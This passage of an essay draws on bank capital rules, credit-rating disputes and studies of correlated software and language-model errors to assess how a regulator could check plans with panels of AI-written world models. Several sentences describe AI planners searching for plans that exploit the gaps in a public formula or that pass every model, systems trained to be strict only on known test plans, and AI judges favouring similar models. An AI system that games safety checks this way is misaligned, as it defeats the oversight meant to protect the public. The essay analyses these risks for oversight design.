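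The European Union is phasing in the floor, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. The UK plans to apply its final Basel rules from January 2027, with a later date for internal models of market risk, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026).

The output floor binds few European banks so far. The European Banking Authority's *The European banking sector enters period of geopolitical uncertainty* (2026) projects that the number of banks bound by the floor will rise from 2 in December 2025 to 33 under full implementation. It gives no percentages, but the EBA's later dashboard for June 2026 covers 129 banks, and the EBA reports a larger effect from the floor there than in previous editions. If the December projections covered a similar number of banks, the floor bound under 2% of them then and would eventually bind about a quarter. *Basel III output floor set to bind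 24% of banks* gives a similar but older worldwide projection of 24% by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021.

### The dispute over the floor

European banks want to soften the floor. Arnal and Lannoo report that the European Banking Federation thinks the current rules strike the wrong balance between the floor and other capital requirements. The federation wants to extend the temporary relief that came with the floor, apply the floor only to a banking group as a whole and not also to each subsidiary, and make it more sensitive to risk. Lowering the floor from 72.5% is a lower priority for the federation. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, another industry group, wants some of the temporary relief made permanent, including for low-risk mortgages and companies without a credit rating.

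Banks have a serious argument that the floor makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk. Suppose a bank can make one of two loans of €100, both with a standardised weight of 100%. Its own model, built honestly, gives the safer loan a weight of 40% and the riskier one 70%. If the floor already binds and continues to bind, either loan adds €72.5 to the bank's risk-weighted assets. The riskier loan pays more interest and needs no more capital than the safer one, so the floor encourages the bank to choose it. A panel of world models could create a similar incentive if one crude and very pessimistic model always determined the result. Sponsors would then design their plans to pass that model and ignore hazards that only the better models include.

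Arnal and Lannoo agree that uniform weights can mislead when banks have very different businesses. But they argue that the floor works only if internal models cannot push requirements too far below a common reference, and that the cost to the banking sector is small. They find no evidence that capital requirements have limited lending in the euro area. Rather than lower the floor, they would fix specific problems, such as cases where a supervisor makes a bank hold capital twice for the same model risk. They suspect that many of the complaints are less about lending than about losing the advantage banks used to get from lenient models.

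The figures mostly support them on the total cost. The EBA projects that full implementation would raise European banks' minimum requirement for Tier 1 capital, the main loss-absorbing kind, by 4.7% on average. Some banks would be short of capital, by a combined €12.7 billion, which is less than 1% of the high-quality capital European banks already hold. Supervisory data do not yet capture some temporary relief for credit risk, so the final cost may be higher.

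But averages can hide large effects on individual banks. In the Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026), the floor alone adds 3.6% to the minimum Tier 1 requirement of a sample of smaller or less international banks, though other changes reduce their total increase to 0.8%. Even when the average increase is low, the floor is a false alarm for a bank with an unusually safe loan book that the formula treats as ordinary.

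One form of the relief weakens the floor by making it depend partly on the bank's own model, which the floor is meant to constrain. Until the end of 2032, EU rules let banks use a standardised weight of 65%, instead of the usual 100%, for certain companies without a credit rating if the bank estimates the company's probability of default at no more than 0.5%. For a €100 loan, this lowers the contribution to the floor from €72.5 to about €47. A bank whose estimate is 0.55% therefore has an incentive to revise its assumptions to qualify for the lower weight.

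The European Commission asked in 2026 whether to change the floor, and PwC Legal expects legislative text in the first quarter of 2027, according to *The European Commission's report on banking competitiveness*. Arnal and Lannoo warn that many small requests for relief could each look defensible but together erode the floor. A panel's rules could erode in the same way if companies keep asking for reasonable exceptions.

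### Did banks understate their risks?

Comparing banks' reported risk weights cannot settle this question, because some banks do make safer loans. In 2013, the Basel Committee therefore asked 32 large international banking groups to assess the same hypothetical loans to governments, banks and companies. Arnal and Lannoo report that, if each bank had started with a 10% capital ratio, the differences between models would have moved that ratio by no more than one percentage point at 22 of the 32 banks, and by as much as two points in either direction at the outliers. Because the loans were identical, these differences came from the models and from how supervisors treated those models.

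That exercise shows how much models' results can differ, but not whether banks slanted them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested this in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), using records of individual loans in Germany. German banks began using internal models for capital requirements in 2007 and moved their loan portfolios over gradually, so the researchers could compare loans under internal models with loans still under the standardised approach, and check the predictions against later defaults.

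"The Limits of Model-Based Regulation" reports that banks systematically understated risk when they used their own models to set capital requirements, and that banks with more to gain understated it more. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans assessed this way, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave to the regulator. Honest modelling error would not explain that pattern as well.

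US banks often lend to a company jointly, and each bank makes its own estimate of the company's probability of default. Plosser and Santos compared these estimates in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018). Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates than their partners on the same loan. The pattern also held for the same bank over time, so it can't be explained by some banks always having optimistic modellers alone. The bias was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to detect. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained the interest rates that lenders charged less well.

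Neither study is enough by itself, but together they make a strong case that banks choose favourable assumptions when they benefit from doing so, even under supervision. Plosser and Santos can show that one lender is more optimistic than another, but not which is right. Behn and colleagues can compare estimates with actual defaults, but their evidence comes from one country and from years that include a financial crisis, when defaults would have exceeded many honest forecasts.

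Joint loans are also the closest thing in banking to a panel. Suppose three lenders put the probability of default at 0.5%, 0.8% and 1.2%. Each normally calculates its capital from its own estimate. Under a unanimity rule, all three would have to use 1.2%. A lender short of capital could then no longer gain by lowering its estimate, as long as one partner had no reason to do the same. But the partners might learn to lower their estimates together, since a cautious bank would raise every other lender's capital requirement.

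European supervisors have since tightened the rules on internal models and compare the results every year. The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) is the most recent comparison and uses data from the end of 2024. Between 2015 and 2024, differences between banks' estimates of the probability of default narrowed for several types of loan. Estimates of how much a bank would lose after a default showed no clear trend, or only a slight narrowing. Banks now use internal models for less than half of their performing loans and other exposures, though the share is 57.6% at the largest banks and 13.3% at smaller ones.

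Smaller differences between banks are welcome, but they would also appear if every bank became too optimistic by the same amount. The same report contains a hint of this. Default rates have risen since 2022 for most kinds of lending to households and small businesses, and in some cases the banks' estimated probabilities of default have risen by less. The EBA sees this as a possible loss of caution, but the estimates may also be lagging because banks are supposed to base them on long-run averages.

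The report also compares the default probabilities banks estimate for capital requirements with those they estimate for their financial accounts. The accounting estimate is usually lower. For company loans under the advanced approach, the median bank's accounting estimate is 81% of its regulatory one, and for mortgages it is 63%. For roughly a quarter of banks, the accounting estimate is higher. Regulatory estimates include safety margins and minimum values, and accounting estimates respond more to the current economy, so a large gap between two models from the same bank can reflect their different purposes rather than gaming.

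Models of market risk agree more closely, but not equally for every kind of loss. Across the 43 banks in the exercise that use such models, the EBA (2026) reports historically low variation in *value at risk*, the loss that a bank should exceed only on rare days. Variation remains higher for the version that assumes a period of financial stress, and for the charge that covers defaults and downgrades. Supervisors considered most of the deviations justified and raised few concerns. The same problem is likely when comparing world models, since the three flood curves also differ most in the extremes.

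### When credit ratings disagree

The standardised approach still relies partly on models, because many of its risk weights depend on credit ratings. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower normally chooses and pays the agency. For loans to companies, Basel's current weights are 20% for a rating of AA− or better, 50% for the A grades, 75% for the BBB grades, 100% for the BB grades and 150% below that.

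If a company has two ratings that lead to different weights, the bank has to use the higher weight. With three or more ratings, the bank takes the two lowest weights and uses the higher of those. The table compares this with a rule that always uses the strictest rating.

| Ratings | Risk weights | Weight under Basel | Weight under the strictest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, BBB | 50%, 75% | 75% | 75% |
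| A, A, BBB | 50%, 50%, 75% | 50% | 75% |
| A, BBB, BB | 50%, 75%, 100% | 75% | 100% |
| AA, A, BB, BB | 20%, 50%, 100%, 100% | 50% | 100% |

With two ratings, Basel's rule is the same as the unanimity rule. With three it is the median, and with four or more it can be more lenient than the median. In the second row, a company with an A and a BBB can pay for a third rating. If that is also an A, the risk weight falls from 75% to 50%, and if it is a BBB or worse, the weight stays at 75%. So a third rating can lower the weight but never raise it. To limit selection, Basel requires banks to choose agencies and use their ratings consistently, instead of picking the best rating for each loan, but this doesn't stop a borrower from commissioning another rating.

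Borrowers do seem to buy third ratings for regulatory reasons. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2012) studied US corporate bonds, where many investors face rules that treat multiple ratings in much the same way. Many of these rules depend on whether a bond is investment grade. The rating agencies Moody's and S&P sometimes disagree about this, and a rating from Fitch can then decide. The paper found that additional ratings mattered mainly for such purposes and added little information about default risk. It did not find support for *rating shopping*, in which a borrower asks several agencies for ratings and publishes only the favourable ones.

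The evidence of shopping is better for mortgage-backed securities, which pass on payments from large pools of home loans. A bank that creates them can ask agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire only the generous ones. *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) found that, outside the top AAA grade, securities with one rating suffered larger losses than those with several. One would expect this if banks had passed over agencies that would have rated the securities lower.

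Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013) that requiring two ratings does not solve the problem. They studied collateralised debt obligations, which repackage pools of loans and bonds into layers of different risk. Investors paid extra for AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P, yet those layers defaulted more often than AAA layers rated by only one of them. The agencies also raised their ratings above what their own models supported when the competitor's assumptions were more lenient, a practice the study calls *catering*.

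The securities with two ratings may have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not capture. Even so, catering is a more serious problem for the unanimity rule than shopping is. Registering every commissioned opinion exposes shopping, but it does not help if the strict agency has already relaxed its standards to keep the customer. In that case, the two agencies' agreement means very little. This is one more reason to pay the people who build world models from a central fund, as the regulator in the Gujarat experiment did with auditors.

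### Using these rules for AI-written models

A regulator could add a fixed formula to a panel of AI-written world models. For reservoirs, she might publish a rule that every plan must also pass with a flood curve of shape 0.2. The rule would apply whichever engineer the company hired and whatever that engineer believed about the river. The reservoir plan would fail, because its yearly chance of an excessive inflow under that curve is 0.0125.

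She should not copy Basel's discount along with the idea. Multiplying 0.0125 by 0.725 gives about 0.009, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the plan would pass if the only other model on the panel used shape 0. The discount makes sense for banks because the rulebook's weights are crude and a bank with a good model deserves some credit for it. For a safety threshold, it would mean approving plans that are too dangerous by the regulator's own formula.

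A formula also has weaknesses that a newly written model might not have. It is public before the sponsor writes the plan, so an AI planner can search for plans that exploit its gaps. If it leaves out landslides, it will miss landslide risk in every plan. EU rules, for example, give a risk weight of zero to member states' bonds in their own currency, yet Greece's 2012 debt restructuring caused heavy losses for its lenders. A bank that applied the formula correctly could have held no capital against its losses on Greek bonds. The formula should therefore be an additional check, not a replacement for one of the model authors.

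It may also be hard to write one. Bank regulators can set weights for mortgages because there are millions of similar mortgages with known outcomes. An AI system's plan for a new kind of laboratory or power grid might not belong to any category with known outcomes. A regulator could still set minimum values for individual assumptions. Banks had to assume they would lose at least 10% of a mortgage's value on average after a default, and according to the EBA's figures, many would otherwise have estimated less. The EU lowered that minimum to 5% starting in 2025. But a minimum only works for an assumption that someone has identified in advance, so it wouldn't prevent leniency spread across thirty small choices.

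The Basel Committee's hypothetical portfolio would be easier to copy. A regulator could give every AI author the same hundred test plans, including some with known hazards, and compare the verdicts. Such an exercise took considerable staff time at thirty-two banks, but AI systems could repeat it whenever a developer releases a new version. The regulator could also tell half of the authors, at random, that a sponsor hopes the plan will pass. If those authors are more lenient than the rest, that is evidence of bias, even if no one knows which model is right. The regulator would have to keep the test plans secret, or developers could train their systems to be strict on those plans alone.

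Challenger models are useful before the verdict on a plan. A second AI system can look for unit errors, rebuild a model from its description, or find an assumption that would alter the result if changed slightly. Unlike at a bank, the sponsor's managers should not decide how to respond to its findings. The regulator also has a problem similar to one banks have with outside vendors, who may not share the code, data or methods behind their models. She could read every line of an AI-written world model and still not know why its author left out an upstream dam.

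No bank rule uses the most pessimistic result from several independently written models, except in the special case of two credit ratings, so banking offers no direct test of a full panel. Joint loans could provide one, because US supervisors already collect different banks' default estimates for the same borrowers. They could calculate what would have happened if every lender had used the highest estimate, comparing the number of failing borrowers identified with the extra capital required for sound ones. This would be a far cheaper first trial than one that starts with reservoirs, though it would not show how banks would behave once the rule was in force.

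## Why separately written models miss the same hazards

If three assigned authors each miss a danger 30% of the time, a dangerous plan has a 2.7% chance of passing under all three of their models, assuming their errors are independent. Errors are independent when one author's mistake makes another author's neither more nor less likely. Good appointment rules can remove the company's influence and keep the authors from copying each other, but they do not make the authors' errors independent.

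Flood engineers learn from much the same textbooks, so they can make the same mistakes even when they work separately. If the river's gauge reads too low during large floods, every model fitted to its record will also contain the same error. Other hazards are easy for anyone to overlook. For example, the documents about the upstream dam's condition belong to another company, so engineers working separately would all overlook that danger.

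Software engineers have argued about this problem since the 1970s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and compares their results. The computer usually uses the majority's result, but some systems were closer to the unanimity rule. The railway in Gothenburg ran two programs and turned its signals red if they disagreed. Such a system is dangerous only when both programs make the same mistake, so its designers needed to know how often that would happen.

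### Varying difficulty makes misses coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that whenever some cases are harder than others, separately written programs fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. The argument also applies to world models if we treat each dangerous plan as a case and each missed hazard as a failure.

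Let θ(x) be the share of all possible authors whose model would miss the danger in plan x. This is the plan's difficulty. If the regulator picks two authors independently, the chance that both miss the danger in this particular plan is θ(x)². But she does not know which plan she will receive, so she has to average over all dangerous plans:

P(one author misses) = E[θ]

P(both authors miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

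Here E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between plans. If the two authors' misses were independent, the chance that both miss a dangerous plan would be (E[θ])², the product of their miss rates. The variance is zero if all dangerous plans are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and both authors miss the same plan more often than they would under independence.

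Suppose 80% of dangerous plans involve ordinary floods, which an author misses 15% of the time, and 20% involve the dam upstream, which an author misses 90% of the time. The average miss rate is still 30%.

| Dangerous plans | One author misses | Two authors both miss | Three authors all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floods (80%) | 15% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Dam upstream (20%) | 90% | 81% | 72.9% |
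| All | 30% | 18% | 14.9% |
| All, if errors were independent | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |

The variance of difficulty here is 0.09, which accounts for the gap between 9% and 18%. Even though the two authors have not communicated, learning that the first missed a danger raises the chance that the second missed it too from 30% to 60%, because the plan is now more likely to be one of the hard ones.

This problem also affects models written by good authors. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every version of a program handles 99% of its inputs correctly and a typical version fails on 0.58% of them. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.37%, about a hundred times as many, because the failures are concentrated on a few hard inputs. Adding a second version therefore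 prevents only about a third of the first version's failures.

Hard cases cause more failures under majority voting, which Eckhardt and Lee studied, than under unanimity. With one hypothetical set of difficulties, they found that a majority vote would need 17 versions to reach a failure rate below one in a billion, although independence would predict five. If most authors get a case wrong, adding authors makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Under the unanimity rule, one author who notices the danger is enough to block the plan. In the reservoir example, a very large panel that decided by majority would pass nearly every dangerous plan involving the dam upstream. A panel that required unanimity would catch them if it were large enough, but it would need 29 authors to bring the overall miss rate below 1%, compared with four if errors were independent. Those extra authors would also reject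 more safe plans.

### Choosing authors who find different things hard

The regulator may do better by choosing authors who use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. If authors using method A find plan x hard to degree θA(x) and authors using method B find it hard to degree θB(x), then

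P(both miss) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if plans that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two models miss the same danger less often than they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose half of all dangerous plans involve floods and half involve landslides. A hydrologist misses 10% of the flood dangers and 50% of the landslide dangers, and a geologist misses 50% and 10%. Each misses 30% overall.

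| Panel | Both miss, floods | Both miss, landslides | Both miss, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hydrologists | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| Two geologists | 25% | 1% | 13% |
| One of each | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Independence would give 9%. The mixed panel does better than that, and two authors from the same profession do worse.

The advantage is fragile, though. Suppose a tenth of dangerous plans instead involve the dam upstream, which each profession misses 90% of the time. The mixed panel then misses 12.6% of dangerous plans, barely below the 13.0% expected if the two members' misses were independent. A hydrologist and a geologist complement each other only on hazards that at least one of them was trained to look for.

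It is also hard to show that two methods have a negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues report one experimental dataset in which it was negative, but they call that case contrived and see no way to justify assuming it in a real project. Even with a positive covariance, two different methods beat two uses of the same method if they are equally reliable on average. With three equally good methods and five authors, in theory it is best to spread the authors as evenly as possible, for example two, two and one. This holds for systems that fail only when every version fails, like a panel under the unanimity rule. When three versions decide by majority vote, using different methods can make the system less reliable.

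A method that is very different but much less reliable may be a bad choice, because it could miss most landslides even if its errors were hardly correlated with a hydrologist's.

Differences between authors can also be superficial. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment is described below, mention a study that used specifications in three languages, all written by the same person, and they considered the independence "syntactic only". Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent the faults behind correlated failures. Having one author use Python and another use R probably would not help a panel much either.

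This theory is not specific to computer programs. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood generalises a similar model of hardware, in which components fail together because operating conditions vary. He again finds that deliberate diversity could in theory make joint failures rarer than they would be if components failed independently.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

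The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

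The researchers then ran all 27 programs on another million random tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the reference or if it crashed. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests.

However, two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson's statistical test gave a score of 100.51, where any score above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

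Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program also failed all of them. If the two programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Knight and Leveson's counts can also show how a panel under the unanimity rule would have performed. For each group size, the table gives the number of tests on which every program in the group fails, averaged over all possible groups.

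| Programs in the group | Tests per million on which all fail | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

Three programs were wrong together about 7,000 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, but only about 1/640 as often as a single program was wrong. Using several programs therefore provides most of the available protection, though a regulator who assumed independent errors would be far too confident in it.

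The shared mistakes were subtle. Several conditions required the program to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot the case of 180 degrees. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed an incomplete analysis of the possible cases, not the specification. Leaving a hazard out of a world model is a similar mistake.

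Programs could also fail together without containing the same mistake. Knight and Leveson explained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the faults behind the shared failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in completely different parts of the programs. So a regulator who compares world models line by line and finds no passages in common has not shown that their errors are independent.

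They wrote the reply because supporters of N-version programming had attacked the study. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped develop the method, and several of his former students argued that the programs were small classroom exercises written without proper development rules or enough testing. They cited their own study, in which teams wrote a program in six different languages. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

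Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail on the same inputs, and that the UCLA study had not tested independence. They also cited a NASA-led project in which four universities wrote 20 programs. Its researchers, including one of the critics, also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson are defending their own experiment, but they are right that a claim of independence needs a statistical test. The objection about students has some merit, though it is not obvious that professionals, who share more training and habits, would make more varied mistakes.

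Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence failed for this particular problem, and that engineers should not rely on calculations that assume it. Much of the dispute was about a stronger conclusion than this. Littlewood and colleagues note that people have often cited the result as a reason not to use several versions at all. Yet groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some single programs were still more reliable than some groups of three, so the average is weak evidence about any particular group.

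Recent studies of AI-written programs have also rejected the hypothesis that separately written versions fail independently. They include *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment, and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which makes a larger comparison. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought the specification was not to blame in their study. If Ron and colleagues are right, the brief shared by a panel's model writers deserves as much scrutiny as the writers themselves.

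In one way, the experiment makes panels of world models look too promising. No test caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so on every test, any group of nine would have included at least one program that answered correctly. But the specification listed all fifteen conditions that a program had to check, so no student could miss a condition simply by not thinking of it. The author of a world model has to work out which hazards to include.

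### The limit set by a shared blind spot

A simplified version of Eckhardt and Lee's model shows what happens when every author leaves out the same hazard. Suppose a share c of dangerous plans lies in a shared blind spot, so every model passes them. Each model misses any other dangerous plan with probability m, independently of the other models. The probability that a dangerous plan passes all N models is then

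c + (1 − c)m^N

The table below gives the results for c = 0.02 and m = 0.2. The last column shows what a regulator would expect if she knew only that a single model misses 21.6% of dangerous plans and assumed that errors were independent.

| Models on the panel | Dangerous plans that pass | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.03% | 0.05% |

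The first two extra models prevent most of the misses, and the next two prevent very few. The miss rate never falls below 2%, however many models the regulator adds. With five models, the true miss rate is already more than forty times what she would expect if the models' misses were independent.

Once the panel has a few models, more careful work on hazards the authors already consider makes little difference. Halving m to 0.1 on a panel of five reduces the miss rate from 2.03% to 2.00%, while halving c to 0.01 reduces it to 1.03%. A regulator with money for one more author should therefore look for someone likely to notice a hazard the others have all left out, even if that person models ordinary floods less accurately.

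The value of c also depends on where the plans come from. It may be much higher for an AI system's plans than for a human engineer's, because a search over many plans tends to find those that wrongly pass under every model.

Measuring c is difficult. If the panel caught all of 149 test plans with known hazards, the regulator could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 2% of plans of that kind. Lowering that limit to one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 plans. Similarly, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in software when the required reliability is extremely high.

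The regulator can use a dangerous plan as a test only if somebody already knows it is dangerous, so adding more test plans would still leave out the hazards nobody has thought of. Those are the hazards that all the models are most likely to miss. Plans based on past accidents would help a little, since at least some of those accidents surprised the experts of the time.

### Why disagreement is not reassuring

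If three models give very different estimates, a regulator might naturally conclude that their authors thought independently and are unlikely to have all missed the same hazard.

This does not follow. Suppose the true probability of harm is p*, every model omits a hazard that contributes b, and model i also has an error eᵢ of its own. Its estimate is

pᵢ = p* − b + eᵢ

and the difference between two models is

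pᵢ − pⱼ = eᵢ − eⱼ

The shared omission b has cancelled out, so the models' predictions would differ by the same amount whether b were zero or large enough to flood the town.

For example, the company might submit a revised plan that keeps the reservoir slightly lower. The three models put its yearly probability of harm at 0.001, 0.003 and 0.007. These estimates differ sevenfold because the models use different shapes for the flood curve, but all are below the threshold of 0.01, so the plan passes. If all three models omit a failure of the dam upstream that would add 0.015 to each figure, they are all wrong about whether the plan is safe enough.

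Human researchers often disagree widely when they analyse the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratio ranged from 0.89 (slightly fewer red cards for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (far more). Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences.

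All 29 teams nevertheless used the same measure of skin tone, which came from people rating photographs of the players. If the ratings were misleading, every team's result was affected, and comparing the 29 results would not reveal the problem.

Climate models share code as well as data. A research centre usually builds a new model by revising its last one, and centres also borrow components from each other, such as a model of the atmosphere. In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Knutti, Masson and Gettelman built family trees of these models based on how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. They found that most models were closely tied to their predecessors, and some to models from other centres. They warned that this dependence makes results from multiple models harder to interpret and mostly goes unnoticed. Two models with different names may agree because they contain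 the same description of clouds.

Climate models can also share an error while disagreeing about its size. Many of them produce a second band of heavy tropical rain south of the equator that is much weaker in reality. *The double-ITCZ bias in CMIP3, CMIP5, and CMIP6 models* (Tian and Dong, 2020) compared 75 models from three generations and found that both the error and the large differences between models persisted in the newest generation. Researchers know about this error because they can measure rainfall, but nobody has comparable measurements of a flood that happens once in a thousand years.

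A regulator could draw up a similar family tree for her panel, listing the data, software and earlier models each author used. If all three flood curves depend on one gauge, the panel offers no protection against an error in that gauge. She could then ask one author to estimate past floods from sediment or historical records instead. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers do not rely on chance to keep separate designs from sharing faults. They look for ways all the components could fail together and change the designs to prevent them. For the reservoir, someone could assume that every model approved the plan and the dam still failed, then work backwards to possible causes.

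Hazards are harder to find if the modelers work in complete isolation. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch errors in the requirements. Similarly, the operators of a reservoir may know things that are in no dataset, such as the poor condition of a dam upstream. Keeping the modelers apart from each other is sensible, but each of them should be able to question the operators.

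## How similar the errors of AI authors are

Language models could make panels of world models cheap. A regulator could order ten in an afternoon from AI systems built by several companies, and these systems would have no contact with one another and no stake in future work for the electricity company. But they would have learned from much the same public text, as flood engineers learn from the same textbooks, so their world models could share errors.

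The unanimity rule's safety depends on how often every author misses the same danger. Researchers have measured several closely related quantities.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face set covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the set from Stanford's Helm leaderboard covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often, among the questions both got wrong, the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

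| Question set | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing | Pairs above random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 100% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both miss the same danger. Suppose two models each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. They might overlap on only nine, as independence predicts, and choose the same wrong answer on all nine, which would score 100%. Or they might get the same 30 wrong but always choose different wrong answers, which would score 0%. A safety verdict is either pass or fail, so the second pair would be much worse on a panel, because both models would miss the same 30% of dangers instead of 9%.

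The measure is still good evidence of a common cause. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so two models would be unlikely to pick the same one so often unless something in their training or in the question led both to it.

One of the team's simulations is closer to a panel. Each firm in it uses a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviews the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of the 20 firms, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of this agreement is error. But if the models were picking out risky plans instead of good applicants, about a fifth of the plans would not be picked out by any of the 20 firms.

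Sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8 on Hugging Face. Two models from different companies can also make such similar errors that a regulator who used both as authors would effectively have only one. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

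On Helm, the models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same developer. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the researchers' regression predicts that they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts about 74%. This is awkward for a regulator, who would want the most accurate authors.

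Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore compares their agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

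A score of 0 means the models agree as often as they would if their errors were independent, and 1 means they always agree. The simplest version considers only whether each answer is right. Two models that each miss 30% of the questions would then be right together or wrong together 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58) if their errors were independent. If they actually agree in this way 79% of the time, the score is 0.5, and both models miss 19.5% of the questions, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

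Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The errors were more similar in the more accurate groups. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. Mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys might explain some of it. When the key is wrong, accurate models will all give the right answer, and the measure will count this as a shared error.

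They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A regulator should therefore be careful about letting an AI system decide which world models to remove from a panel, because the system may accept mistakes that it would have made itself.

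### Forecasts from three developers

A world model gives a probability of harm, so forecasting is a closer comparison than multiple-choice questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. Errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three systems are effectively a single forecaster with some noise.

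Some of the events dated back to 2019, so the models may have seen the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78 instead of 0.77. This rule catches only obvious leaks, but leaks do not seem to be the main explanation for the correlation. The models are also older, and newer ones may behave differently.

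The error measure is a bigger problem because it counts unpredictable outcomes as forecasting errors. Suppose two forecasters know that a coin is fair and give heads a 50% chance on every toss. Their errors are identical every time, so the correlation is 1, yet neither has made a mistake. Part of Spiro's correlation must come from such outcomes.

Luck cannot explain all of it, however. On the same questions, the combined forecast of Metaculus users had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so the models missed a lot that was predictable. All three models also gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. That bias would cause false alarms on a question such as "Will the dam fail?" but misses on "Will the dam survive?" Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that figure comes from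 other research, so the comparison is only rough.

### Programs written from one specification

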